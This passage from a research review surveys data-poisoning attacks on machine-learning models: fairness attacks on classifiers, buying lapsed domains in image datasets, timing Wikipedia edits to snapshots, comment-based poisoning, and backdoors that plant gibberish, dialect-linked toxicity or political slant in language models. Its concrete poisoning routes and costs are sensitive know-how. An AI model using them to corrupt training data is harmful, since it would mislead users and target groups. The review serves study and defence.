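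For demographic parity, Van and colleagues found that a stricter rule helped. When they tightened the permitted gap from 12 points to 5, the gap after a selection attack aimed at fairness fell from about 20 points to 10, both within 2 points of the clean model's. This fits Blum and colleagues' finding that demographic parity is the easier rule to satisfy on poisoned data. A fairness rule can therefore make a model easier to poison, but the evidence for this is limited to equalised odds and comes mostly from one small table.

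### Why accuracy tests miss the damage

Van and colleagues built their own attacks around a weight w between 0 and 1. The attacker looks for records that maximise

w · (loss of accuracy) + (1 − w) · γ · (fairness gap)

where γ puts the two terms on the same scale. For a COMPAS model with a permitted equalised odds gap of 5 points, the selection attack gave these results at a poisoning rate of 9%:

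| Attacker's aim | Accuracy | Gap on test data |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94.8% | 8 points |
| Accuracy only (w = 1) | 79.6% | 6 points |
| Fairness only (w = 0) | 80.2% | 19 points |

A developer who saw only the accuracy column would notice that something was wrong but couldn't tell the last two models apart, even though one has a gap three times as wide as the other. The attack on accuracy left the groups slightly more equal than in the clean model, because a model that performs equally badly for every group satisfies the rule.

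Damage to a small group barely changes overall accuracy, as in the earlier loan example. If an attacker causes ten wrongful refusals in one group and the resulting shift in the decision boundary happens to correct ten errors in another, accuracy stays the same.

*Adversarial Bias* introduced the most recent of these attacks, the Proportional Fairness Attack, in November 2025. The attacker's ideal model approves everyone in the advantaged group and refuses everyone else. The attacker trains a stand-in model and looks for people for whom its decisions differ from the ideal, such as disadvantaged people it approves. The attacker adds copies of their records with the labels the ideal model would give them, retrains the stand-in, works out which group to draw on next, and repeats. After building 100 candidate sets of poison this way, the attacker keeps the one with the best trade-off between unfairness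 and accuracy. The method doesn't require gradients, so it works against decision trees. Anchoring doesn't require them either, but it had little effect on trees in the same tests.

The abstract describes the effect on accuracy as similar to that of earlier attacks or only slightly worse. The results don't support this. With one poisoned record for every clean one, accuracy fell by between 4 and 42 points across twelve combinations of dataset and model, usually by far more than under the older attacks. These are the changes on COMPAS, with gender as the protected attribute:

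| Attack | Logistic regression: accuracy / equalised odds gap | Decision tree: accuracy / equalised odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| Random anchoring, most accurate candidate | −0.3 / +34 points | −1 / −5 points |
| Random anchoring, most unfair candidate | −13 / +67 points | −2 / −4 points |
| Proportional Fairness Attack | −28 / +77 points | −31 / +78 points |

If the attacker gets everything they want, a large loss of accuracy is unavoidable. On this table, a model that decided by gender alone would be right about 51% of the time, and no developer would deploy it. The dangerous result is in the top row, where the five-year-old anchoring attack widened the gap by 34 points while lowering accuracy by only 0.3 points. An accuracy test would almost certainly miss the attack, because with a test set of roughly 1,400 people, chance alone can move the score by a point or more.

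Checking each group separately would reveal the bias if the developer checks the right groups and has clean data. The need for clean data is easy to overlook. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the training algorithm held the gap between groups to 1 point on the poisoned data, but the gap was 37 points on the clean test set. A developer who sets aside part of a poisoned collection for testing is likely to measure a smaller gap than the real one.

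### From tables of people to web text

These experiments show that an attacker can target fairness separately from accuracy, and can both create disparities and widen existing ones. They are much less informative about how someone would poison web data, because their attackers work with tables in which one column gives each person's group and another gives the correct decision. The attackers can usually falsify the decision, and some can also set any other feature to the value they want. Someone who plants web pages has only unstructured text and images without group labels, and can't express a change such as "raise this feature by 0.3" in a sentence.

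The attackers can also retrain a small classifier as often as they like. Logistic regression on 18 features has about 19 parameters, and Solans and colleagues' gradient involves inverting a matrix with a row and a column for each parameter, which is trivial at that size but infeasible for a model with 32 billion parameters. The Proportional Fairness Attack retrains its stand-in model many times for each of 100 candidates, which would take far too much computation with a large language model. An attacker on a large model would have to prepare the poison on a small one and hope that it also works on the large one. The results on transfer are mildly encouraging for the attacker, but they concern classifiers trained on samples of the same table.

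The simplest attacks have the closest counterparts on the web. Selecting genuine records without altering them resembles publishing a slanted selection of true stories. Chang and colleagues show that selection alone can be enough for an attack to work, at least under a strict fairness rule. Anchoring resembles writing pages that look like existing ones about a group but reach the opposite conclusion. The attacker would have to vary the wording, because deduplication would reduce plain copies to one.

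Developers don't pretrain language models under equalised odds, so the finding about fairness rules doesn't apply to them directly. A related risk could arise when a developer repeats scarce material, such as text in a minority language, to improve the model's performance for speakers of that language. Any poison in that material would be repeated too, though none of these experiments tests this risk.

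The attack on equalised odds depended on outnumbering a particular subgroup, with about 1.4 poisoned records for each genuine one. At that ratio, an attack on the small ethnic group in the earlier example, which has 100,000 documents, would take about 140,000 pages. That is far fewer than the 315 million pages needed to add one poisoned document for every ten clean ones across a mix the size of Olmo 3's.

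## Getting poison into web-scale data, and how much it takes

An attacker who has written 140,000 pages still has to get them into a training set. Earlier research mostly assumed this was possible. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues examined this step in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* and found two cheap ways to do it, one for image datasets and one for Wikipedia.

### Buying the addresses in an image dataset

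To avoid storage costs and copyright problems, publishers release many image datasets as lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. By then, some of the domains have lapsed. Anyone who buys a lapsed domain can serve any image at the old address, and the list will still pair it with the original caption.

Carlini and colleagues looked for lapsed domains in ten datasets in 2022. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of 408 million captioned images. These are the minimum shares that $1,000 would have bought in five of the datasets:

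| Dataset | Images listed | On lapsed domains | Buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% (230,000 images) |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% (750,000 images) |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% (200,000 images) |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% (14,000 images) |
| FaceScrub | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% (610 images) |

Older datasets tend to be easier to poison, but new ones can be poisoned too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and by the day of its release, domains hosting 0.1% of its data were already for sale. People also keep downloading these datasets. Researchers bought six domains from each dataset, returned an error message to every visitor, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned.

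The attacker can't change the captions, but can read them to choose which domains to buy. To test whether this is enough, Carlini and colleagues trained a model that matches pictures to text on an altered local copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten words, such as "apple", they found 1,000 buyable images with that word in the caption and replaced them all with one unrelated picture. Those 1,000 images were 0.00025% of the dataset, and the model gave the planted picture the wrong label in 60% of cases. In a parallel test, harmless pictures placed under captions marked unsafe set off an image generator's safety filter in about 90% of cases. An attacker could also choose captions that name a nationality, but the experiment changed how the model labeled one picture, which is a much smaller effect than changing how it represents a group of people.

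The team searched two datasets for domains that had changed both owner and content, and found no sign that anyone had used this method. The one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements on it.

The proposed fix is to publish a cryptographic hash with each address. A hash is a short code computed from the file that changes if the file changes at all, so the downloader can discard any picture that doesn't match. Six of the ten datasets now come with hashes, and the most popular download tool can check them. But the check is optional, and it can reject most of the images in a dataset. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the mismatched images had probably just been resized or compressed again. Three datasets that appeared after the first version of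 the paper had no hashes.

### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Wikipedia doesn't allow crawlers on its live site, so developers train on the complete snapshots it publishes. Snapshots of the English edition start on the 1st and 20th of each month. Editors undo most vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot taken before they do keeps the vandalised text permanently.

Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker can work out when the snapshot program will reach a given article. The program goes through the articles in a fixed order at a nearly constant speed, so

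time for this article ≈ start of this snapshot + (time for this article last time − start of last snapshot)

Most predictions were right to within about 30 minutes. The times in the previous snapshot are themselves estimates, which adds roughly another half hour of uncertainty. About 32% of reversions took longer than an hour, so a well-timed edit has a fair chance of getting into the snapshot. The team conservatively estimated this chance at 6.5% for the English edition. The figure makes more sense as the success rate of a single edit than as the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could poison, which is how the paper presents it. Poisoning that share would mean vandalising every article, and Wikipedia would block the attacker long before then. An attacker who wants to poison only a few articles can keep trying.

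Wikipedia editions in smaller languages are often more vulnerable than the English one. Of 35 non-English editions, 22 were easier to poison, and the median success rate was 8.2%. Their snapshots take less time and run more regularly, so an attacker can better predict when the snapshot will reach an article. Training sets for these languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia. A poisoning campaign against a minority might therefore be most effective in a language with few editors, although nobody has tested this.

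Wikipedia could take its snapshots in random order over 24 hours, which the team estimates would protect 89.5% of articles from a single edit. It could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply the corrections that trusted moderators make in that time. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before publication, but the paper's 2024 version records no change in the procedure.

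### Comments on other people's pages

Neither fix works for Common Crawl, which supplies most of the training text for recent language models, because there is no trusted earlier copy to compare a page with and no moderator who checks the whole web. Wikipedia's share has also shrunk, from 4.3% of the training data for the first Olmo models to 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3. Poisoning 6.5% of Wikipedia would have affected about 0.28% of the older data, but only about 0.004% of the documents in the newer corpus.

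Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied a route through the rest of the web, which is to post comments on pages that belong to other people. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4%. They then swapped real comments for planted ones in their own copies of the pages, and ran these through the text extraction and filters used for Dolma 3. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of those pages got through the filters. Overall, the chance for a page picked at random from the crawl is

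0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the final dataset. Most of these pages have no comments, so an attacker who skipped those would need to post only about 6,300 times, if the crawler picked up every page.

The real number is probably higher than Graf and colleagues' estimate, which leaves out spam filters and moderators because they posted nothing on live sites. They tested the removal of duplicate documents, which had no effect because the pages around the comments differed, but did not test the Olmo pipeline's removal of repeated passages. Advertisements were useless for poisoning because their text is missing from the version of the page that Common Crawl saves.

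Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages before training on them. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed gibberish and other odd-looking poison but kept about two thirds of planted claims that one product was better than another. Rewriting is therefore least effective against fluent opinions, the kind of text most likely to cause bias.

### What survives chatbot training

Planted text achieves nothing if the model doesn't learn from it, or if later training erases what it learned. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to test this on language models trained from scratch. They built models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, and trained each on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison. They then turned the models into chatbots, first by fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers and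 then by preference training. They tried four attacks:

| What the attacker wants | Trigger | Effect after chatbot training |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish instead of an answer | Yes | Survived, in up to 100% of answers |
| Repetition of the user's private prompt | Yes | Survived |
| Compliance with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable increase |
| Preference for a chosen product or a false fact | No | Survived |

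The gibberish attack also survived at a poisoning rate of 0.001%, but Zhang and colleagues didn't try the other three at rates below 0.1%. In the attack on harmful requests, the trigger changed the model's behaviour, but the answers were often incoherent rather than dangerous.

The last attack, called belief manipulation, is the closest to bias. It needs no trigger, so it affects everyone who asks about the topic. The team chose 50 pairs of competing products, such as HP and Epson printers, and 50 factual comparisons, such as whether a hippopotamus is heavier than an elephant. The attacker promoted a randomly chosen product in each product pair and the wrong answer in each factual comparison. For each pair, GPT-4o wrote 50 questions, each with one answer favouring each side. The team put 40 of these questions into the training data with the attacker's answers and kept the other ten for testing.

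The test compared the probabilities a model gave to a sentence such as "HP makes more ink-efficient printers than Epson" and to the same sentence with the brands swapped. The poisoned chatbots gave the attacker's preferred version the higher probability more often than the clean ones did, for both products and facts. In one sample answer, the 7-billion-parameter chatbot wrote that Texas is smaller than California and gave made-up areas for both.

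This test works much like the CrowS-Pairs benchmark for stereotypes. An experimenter could replace the printer brands with two ethnic groups without changing the rest of the method. At least 50 comparisons shared the 0.1% of training data that was poisoned, so the poison for each made up at most 0.002% of the training data.

Other parts of the design favoured the attacker. Forty short dialogues come to perhaps 2,400 tokens, but the poison for each comparison came to one or two million, so each dialogue must have appeared hundreds of times. The researchers added the poison after filtering, whereas a real pipeline would remove most of these copies. They also formatted the poison as conversations between a user and an assistant, which are rare on web pages.

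Graf and colleagues repeated the experiment with lower poisoning rates and plainer text. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters to prefer Citroën to Renault, Boeing to Airbus or Pfizer to Moderna, with one pair per model. The table shows how many percentage points more often the poisoned models preferred the attacker's side than clean models did, averaged over the three pairs:

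| Model size | Poisoning rate | After pretraining | After fine-tuning on clean chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Pretraining gave the larger model a clear preference even at a poisoning rate of 0.001%, but fine-tuning removed most of it. The remaining two or three points may be noise, since the test covered only three pairs with 20 comparisons each. When the poison was plain text without speaker labels, the effect on the largest model after fine-tuning was −0.3 points, effectively zero. This result counts against the threat because plain text is the format closest to an ordinary web page.

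Zhang and colleagues also used preference training, but they found a lasting effect in models up to five times larger. It is unclear why the results differ. The two teams used different fine-tuning data and different numbers of comparisons, and no experiment has varied these one at a time. The evidence that a planted preference survives in a finished chatbot is mixed.

### A fixed number or a fixed percentage

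Both teams measured poison as a percentage of the training data. If an attack needs a fixed percentage, large models are very hard to attack, because they train on so much text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the percentage matters at all. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The other half, which were all models of the two smallest sizes, received half or twice that amount. The team put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens. The attack succeeded if the model wrote normally without the trigger and produced gibberish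 after it.

With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The table compares this with a rate of 0.1%, and adds the 5.9 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's pretraining:

| Training set | Documents needed if the attack takes 0.1% | 250 documents as a share of the data |
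|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600-million-parameter model) | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 260 billion tokens (13-billion-parameter model) | 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| 5.9 trillion tokens (Olmo 3) | 3.5 million | 0.000007% |

The attacker's work grows with the model if an attack requires a fixed percentage of the training data, but stays the same if it requires a fixed number of poisoned documents, even as the places to plant text increase. The bottom row is an extrapolation, because the Olmo mix is more than 20 times the size of the largest training set in the experiment.

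Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they resumed the training of an existing model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They found it again in fine-tuning, where a trigger made a chatbot comply with harmful requests. (Whether larger models learn poisoned behaviour faster in fine-tuning is a separate question.)

The experiments didn't show that these backdoors would survive in a finished chatbot. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, and briefly fine-tuning the model to answer German questions in English almost eliminated it. However, this fine-tuning targeted the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't design such training.

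Graf and colleagues use Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 documents to argue that comments are a practical route for poison. But the comments they planted averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, so it would take about 8,400 of them to supply as much text as those 250 documents. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments would be enough.

The fixed number is also a poor guide to general damage to a model. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) mixed gibberish and English documents that switch to French into the training data of models of four sizes, and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. Their sensitivity to the poison depended on model size and how far training had progressed.

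### When the poison has competition

Poisoning 250 documents may not be enough to bias a model against a group of people. The trigger in these experiments is a string that hardly ever occurs in normal text, so the model learns what should follow it only from the poisoned documents. An ethnic group or a religion, however, already appears in many other documents, and most of them will contradict the poisoned ones.

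How a model resolves such conflicts is the subject of Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*. They took finished models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and trained them further on thousands of statements about 52 well-known facts, some true and some false, such as that Marseille is the capital of France. They varied the false share:

| False share of the statements | Answers that switched to the false version |
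|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55% |

In this experiment, the share of false statements mattered a great deal. It is a share of what the model read about those facts, not of the whole training set, so it is relevant to small groups. In the earlier example, an attacker wrote a sixth of all the documents about a small ethnic group with only 20,000 pages. That falls between the first two rows, so if the figures carried over, the attacker would change a noticeable minority of answers. They may well not, because the models had already learned the right answers in pretraining and then read almost nothing but these statements. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the share of false statements from the effect of their number, because more false statements always meant fewer true ones.

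A false claim that a model has learned may not affect everything the model does. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, gave eight models of up to 48 billion parameters further training that included 1,000 false statements about each of several capital cities. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital in 96–100% of cases. The researchers then had a simple program identify the capital among eight cities by asking the model yes-or-no questions. The program chose the false capital only 2 to 14 percentage points more often than it did with models trained on true statements. Conversely, some models that still answered the direct question correctly led the program to the wrong city. A developer who checks for bias by asking a model directly about a group could therefore misjudge how the model would treat members of that group.

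Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, but only 24 faced charges over deliberately lit fires. The researchers trained a model on 100 passages from these posts, mixed into neutral text, and asked it for 12 summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. Over three training runs, 15 of the 36 answers mentioned arson arrests, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after neutral text alone. Thirteen of those 15 answered prompts that didn't mention arson. The models often repeated the arrest story without the false number, so a fact-check of the number would have missed it.

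Of all these results, this one most resembles a hostile stereotype, because the model produces a damaging story nobody requested when asked about a neutral subject. But the passages made up 1.76% of the text in a short round of extra training, a far higher concentration than an outsider could achieve in pretraining. The three runs also varied widely, with 5, 2 and 8 of 12 answers affected.

Developers who search their data for biased statements may not find all the poison. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues show that pretraining can teach a language model a behaviour that appears nowhere in its training data. They designed the method to let dataset owners prove that somebody had trained on their data. Creating the poison requires an optimisation procedure, so it is harder than writing a misleading article.

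### No measurement of social bias

None of these experiments measured how a model treats or portrays people by race, gender, religion or dialect. The planted behaviours were producing gibberish, switching language, leaking prompts, complying with harmful requests, favouring brands and stating false facts. Souly and colleagues mention in a footnote that a trigger could be a feature of how a socio-economic group writes, which would make the attack single out that group. They tested only fixed strings.

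Brand preferences are an imperfect substitute for bias against social groups. The web contains much more text about women or Muslims than about the ink efficiency of printers, so poison about those groups would face more competition. Developers also train chatbots to avoid contempt for social groups, but not to avoid preferences between car makers. However, a model that has already learned stereotypes from ordinary web text might need only a little poison to reinforce them, much as the attacks on small classifiers were most effective where the groups were already far apart.

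A direct test would take little compute, at least on small models. Graf and colleagues report that their largest model took about nine hours to pretrain on four servers. Researchers could repeat the experiment with two social groups in place of Citroën and Renault, and compare the poisoned model with a clean one before and after fine-tuning.

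## Experiments that bias language models

The pretraining experiments used printer brands and capital cities in place of social groups. In fine-tuning experiments, researchers have measured bias directly, including stereotyped answers to speakers of a dialect and slanted answers about a president. These experiments are weak evidence about web data, but they can test whether a modest amount of planted data overcomes the training that discourages chatbots from insulting people.

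### A dialect as the trigger

In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025), Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine used African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect that many Black Americans speak, as the trigger for a backdoor. Because the trigger is a dialect, the poisoned prompts contain no odd strings for a filter to catch. The researchers had GPT-4o write prompts in AAVE paired with toxic answers, each fitting one of ten stereotypes of Black Americans, such as criminality and laziness. They mixed these pairs into Dolly, a public set of 15,000 ordinary requests and answers, and fine-tuned two small chat models from Meta's Llama 3.2 family on the combined data.

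The team then gave each model prompts in AAVE and the same prompts in Standard American English. Detoxify, a program that rates how offensive a text is, scored the answers, apparently on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Poisoned examples | 1 billion parameters: AAVE / standard | 3 billion parameters: AAVE / standard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 / 0.3 | 5.3 / 0.8 |
| *With about 4,000 clean examples* | | |
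| 4 (0.1%) | 1.0 / 0.04 | 1.8 / 1.7 |
| 40 (1%) | 8.0 / 1.8 | 3.4 / 1.2 |
| 200 (5%) | 23.8 / 11.5 | 35.1 / 4.5 |
| *With 15,000 clean examples* | | |
| 50 (0.33%) | 1.0 / 0.6 | 16.6 / 0.4 |
| 100 (0.66%) | 4.4 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.5 |
| 200 (1.31%) | 66.1 / 7.4 | 2.4 / 1.8 |

Abbas and colleagues conclude that even minimal poisoning makes answers to AAVE significantly more toxic while leaving answers to standard English largely unaffected, and that it affects larger models more. Their table only partly supports these claims.

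With 200 poisoned examples, the larger model's toxicity towards AAVE was 35.1 with the smaller clean dataset and 2.4 with the bigger one. Dilution by clean data could explain that drop, but the smaller model's score rose from 23.8 to 66.1 under the same change. Four of the six poisoned versions of the larger model were less toxic towards AAVE than the clean version. The larger model scored higher than the smaller one at only three of the six poisoning rates. In these results, toxicity does not change steadily with the amount of poisoning, and there is no sign that size makes the harm worse.

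Poisoning sometimes raised the score for Standard English too. At a 5% poisoning rate, the smaller model's score rose about fortyfold for both dialects, although the absolute increase was much larger for African American Vernacular English.

Chance may explain much of the irregularity. The scores have no error bars, and the test was probably small. The team also reports the percentage of each model's answers that contained a stereotype, and these percentages are all even numbers, as they would be with 50 answers per model. If the toxicity test was the same size, one very toxic answer could move a score by almost 2 points.

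The appendix contains steadier results. In Mistral-7B, the largest model tested, toxicity for AAVE was 1.0 without poison. It rose to 5.5, 10.8 and 14.5 as the amount of poison increased in the smaller dataset, and to 10.1, 12.2 and 20.0 in the bigger one. Toxicity in a small Qwen model barely changed until the last setting, where it jumped to 24.1, though the model sometimes answered in Chinese, which lowered its scores. Across all four models, 200 poisoned examples widened the gap between the dialects in seven of eight cases, while smaller amounts did so in nine of sixteen. So 200 examples are probably enough to make a small model treat a dialect worse, but the evidence that four or forty are enough is poor.

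The experiment also can't show that models learn to give contemptuous answers to AAVE more readily than to other dialects. The stereotyped answers always followed AAVE prompts, so any working backdoor would produce a stronger reaction to AAVE. A fair comparison would attach equally hostile answers to prompts in another dialect, such as Scots.

Abbas and colleagues also used GPT-4o to judge the answers, because an answer can be polite and still stereotyped. It found stereotypes in 72% of the larger Llama model's answers at a 5% poisoning rate, and also in answers from models with low toxicity scores. Screening only for offensive words would miss these. But GPT-4o may have over-reported stereotypes. It found them in 34% of Qwen's answers after four poisoned examples, and in 38% to 42% after 200. The tables for Qwen and Mistral include no clean model, so the rate without poison could have been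 about the same. GPT-4o's input also included the AAVE prompt and a list of ten stereotypes to choose from.

### Teaching a bias or releasing one

The clean Llama models refused requests for racist content. The poisoned ones complied and used racial slurs, often at the first attempt. The poisoned examples contained none of these slurs, so the models must have learned them in pretraining. Abbas and colleagues infer that the poisoning weakened the safety training that had kept such language out of the models' answers.

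If the attack partly released a bias the model already had, the harmful material comes from ordinary web text that no attacker planted, and anything else that weakens the safety training could also bring it out. If the attack taught the model the bias, the harm depends on what the attacker wrote, and removing those examples before training would prevent it.

The slurs suggest that the poison released bias the model had already learned in pretraining, and so does the rise in toxicity for standard English, which the poison never used. The stereotypes are harder to interpret. They match the ten in the poison, as we would expect if the model had learned them there, but the judge could only choose from those ten, so it would have missed any others that came from pretraining.

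Fine-tuning alone might also have caused some of the damage. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on harmless extracts from books, and OpenAI's automatic checks blocked the resulting model. They note that this fits earlier findings that harmless data can undo safety training. Abbas and colleagues don't make clear whether their clean models were fine-tuned on Dolly or came straight from Meta. If they came straight from Meta, Dolly itself may have weakened the poisoned models' restraints. Their paper also describes the poisoned answers inconsistently, as "toxic" in the account of the design but as free of explicit toxic content in the conclusion.

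Better controls could distinguish between these explanations. One copy of the model would train on Dolly alone, a second on Dolly plus the dialect poison, and a third on Dolly plus harmful answers unrelated to race. Racial stereotypes in the third copy would be strong evidence that training weakened the model's refusals rather than teaching it new associations. Abbas and colleagues measured only what the models wrote. Comparing the models' internal activations before and after poisoning would be a more direct test, since a new association and a weakened refusal should change them in different ways.

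### Learning a group or learning a phrase

A model can also appear to have learned a bias against a group when it has only learned to react to certain words. This is the main problem with *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks* (Yavuz and Gursoy, 2024), which aimed to bias classifiers against strong male actors. Yavuz and Gursoy trained seven kinds of classifier to classify film reviews as positive or negative. In the poisoned reviews, they inserted "He is a strong actor", or a version with a synonym such as "powerful", and changed the label to negative.

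The attack worked well on BERT and RoBERTa, two language models with a little over 100 million parameters each. When 3% or more of the training reviews contained the "powerful" version, both models classified every positive test review with the planted phrase as negative. Accuracy on ordinary reviews usually fell by less than 1 percentage point.

To test whether the models had learned more than a phrase, Yavuz and Gursoy replaced the adjective with one absent from the poisoned data, such as "robust". BERT and RoBERTa often still changed their classification, in up to 100% of cases. But the rest of the sentence stayed the same, so the models could have been reacting to "He is a … actor". When a program paraphrased the whole review, the attack's success rate against these two models fell to 5–16% on the larger dataset at the same poisoning rates, though it reached 42% in one case on the smaller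 dataset.

Yavuz and Gursoy report no control in which the gender is changed. If "She is a strong actress" also makes the review negative, the model has learned nothing about men. Nearly all the success rates are multiples of 1/33, which suggests that they were measured on only 33 reviews. The experiment shows that a planted phrase can change a classifier's output, which earlier work on backdoors had already established, but it doesn't show gender bias.

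### Political slant from a hundred examples

Work on political slant also began with classification. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) pointed out that developers build fine-tuning sets partly from user submissions. They fine-tuned models on ten tasks, such as judging sentiment and detecting toxic comments, with about 500 examples per task. Acting as the attacker, they added 100 examples that mentioned James Bond, spread over five of the tasks. The paper illustrates the danger with Joe Biden, but its main experiments used James Bond.

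When the attacker could falsify labels, a model with 3 billion parameters misclassified 93% of negative texts mentioning James Bond as positive, across 13 tasks it had not been trained on. When the attacker's examples were correctly labelled, the error rate was 56%, or 78% with 400 examples. The new tasks included detecting hate speech and attacks on people's identity. If the trigger were the name of an ethnic group instead of James Bond, a moderation system built on such a model might let through abuse that names the group. Wan and colleagues didn't test this, but their method would need little change to do so.

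*Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (Yan, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on models that write their own answers. The attacker collects questions about a topic and has a capable model answer them under a hidden instruction, for example to describe a politician negatively. The attacker then deletes the instruction and adds only the questions and answers to the training data. A model trained on them behaves as if every question on the topic carried the instruction. Abortion was the hardest topic to shift, with negative answers rising from 10% to 32%.

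In both attacks the slant concerned one name or topic, but Chen, He and colleagues (2024) found in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* that a slant can spread much further. GPT-4 wrote about 6,000 questions on six subjects in US politics, including race, immigration and science, with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each. The team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B on roughly 1,000 answers from one side about one subject, after removing questions that touched on the other five. In a separate run, GPT-4 labelled the models' new answers. The score, which ranges from −1 to 1, was the share of right-leaning answers minus the share of left-leaning ones.

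Both models leaned left at first. After training on right-leaning answers, GPT-3.5 moved by almost the full 2 points on economic questions, and right-leaning answers about race also made it lean strongly right on science. For Llama, 100 answers about gender were enough to shift it sharply on the economy and race. On immigration, 100 left-leaning answers had a clear effect, while 100 right-leaning ones had almost none. When the team mixed 1,000 slanted answers into 52,000 ordinary examples (about 2%), the slant still spread to other subjects.

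The size of these shifts partly reflects how Chen and colleagues asked the questions. Their template tells the model to answer with a distinct political ideology (right, left or neutral) and to state its position clearly. A score near 1 therefore means that the model sides with the right when asked to take a position. Ordinary questions might produce smaller shifts. To check whether the models were merely copying phrases that GPT-4 recognises as partisan, the team also gave them the political compass test, a set of 62 questions written by people. The models moved in the expected directions on that test too.

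The spread from one subject to another also bears on whether poisoning teaches a model a bias or releases one it already has. A thousand answers about race can't teach a model what conservatives think about science. It must have learned in pretraining which opinions tend to go together, and the fine-tuning data determine which set it expresses. If so, a small amount of poison can have broad effects because the model has already learned the rest from web text. Something similar could happen with prejudice, if hostility to one minority usually appears alongside hostility to others in web text. Chen and colleagues' design could easily test this, but they measured opinions about race and gender, and a right-leaning opinion on immigration policy is not the same as worse treatment of immigrants.

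Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025), in *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, extended this work from two sides to a spectrum from the progressive left to the conservative right. They fine-tuned three models to take positions along it and found that fine-tuning had a much greater effect than telling a model in the prompt which position to take.

Bowen and colleagues studied a case with no attacker, in which a company fine-tunes a model to edit news and intends to use balanced articles, but doesn't notice that its collection leans one way. To simulate this, they had Claude 3 answer questions about Joe Biden in the manner of a Fox News commentator, then mixed 25 to 100 of the answers with extracts from books to make sets of 5,000 examples. After fine-tuning on these sets, GPT-4 and GPT-4o came close to the maximum score for slant against Biden on questions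 they hadn't seen in training.

OpenAI's checks failed to catch any of the four versions of GPT-4o with the planted slant, but they blocked the version trained only on book extracts.

### Why hostility is easier to plant than praise

Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, studied a far more powerful attacker, who builds the model, controls all of its fine-tuning and releases it for others to download. In more than 1,000 evaluations, mostly on Llama-2-7B, they tried to plant hostile or favourable views of abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI. Poison made up between 5% and 100% of the fine-tuning data. Another model, GPT-5-nano, rated how negative the answers were on a scale from 0 to 1.

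The clean model scored 0.13. Yan and colleagues' method raised this to 0.38 on average, and to 0.49 in a variant where each planted answer began with an ordinary one. Attempts to plant praise had almost no effect. The lowest score was 0.10, and some attempts made the model slightly more negative.

Das and colleagues offer two reasons. The model was already favourable, which left little room for improvement, as Yan and colleagues had suggested. They also argue that favourable answers are harder to learn, because the clean model found the planted praise less predictable than the planted criticism. This difference in predictability was small for abortion and larger for Biden and OpenAI. Part of their evidence is a comparison of the total probability of whole answers. That probability falls as answers get longer, so a difference in length could explain some of the gap.

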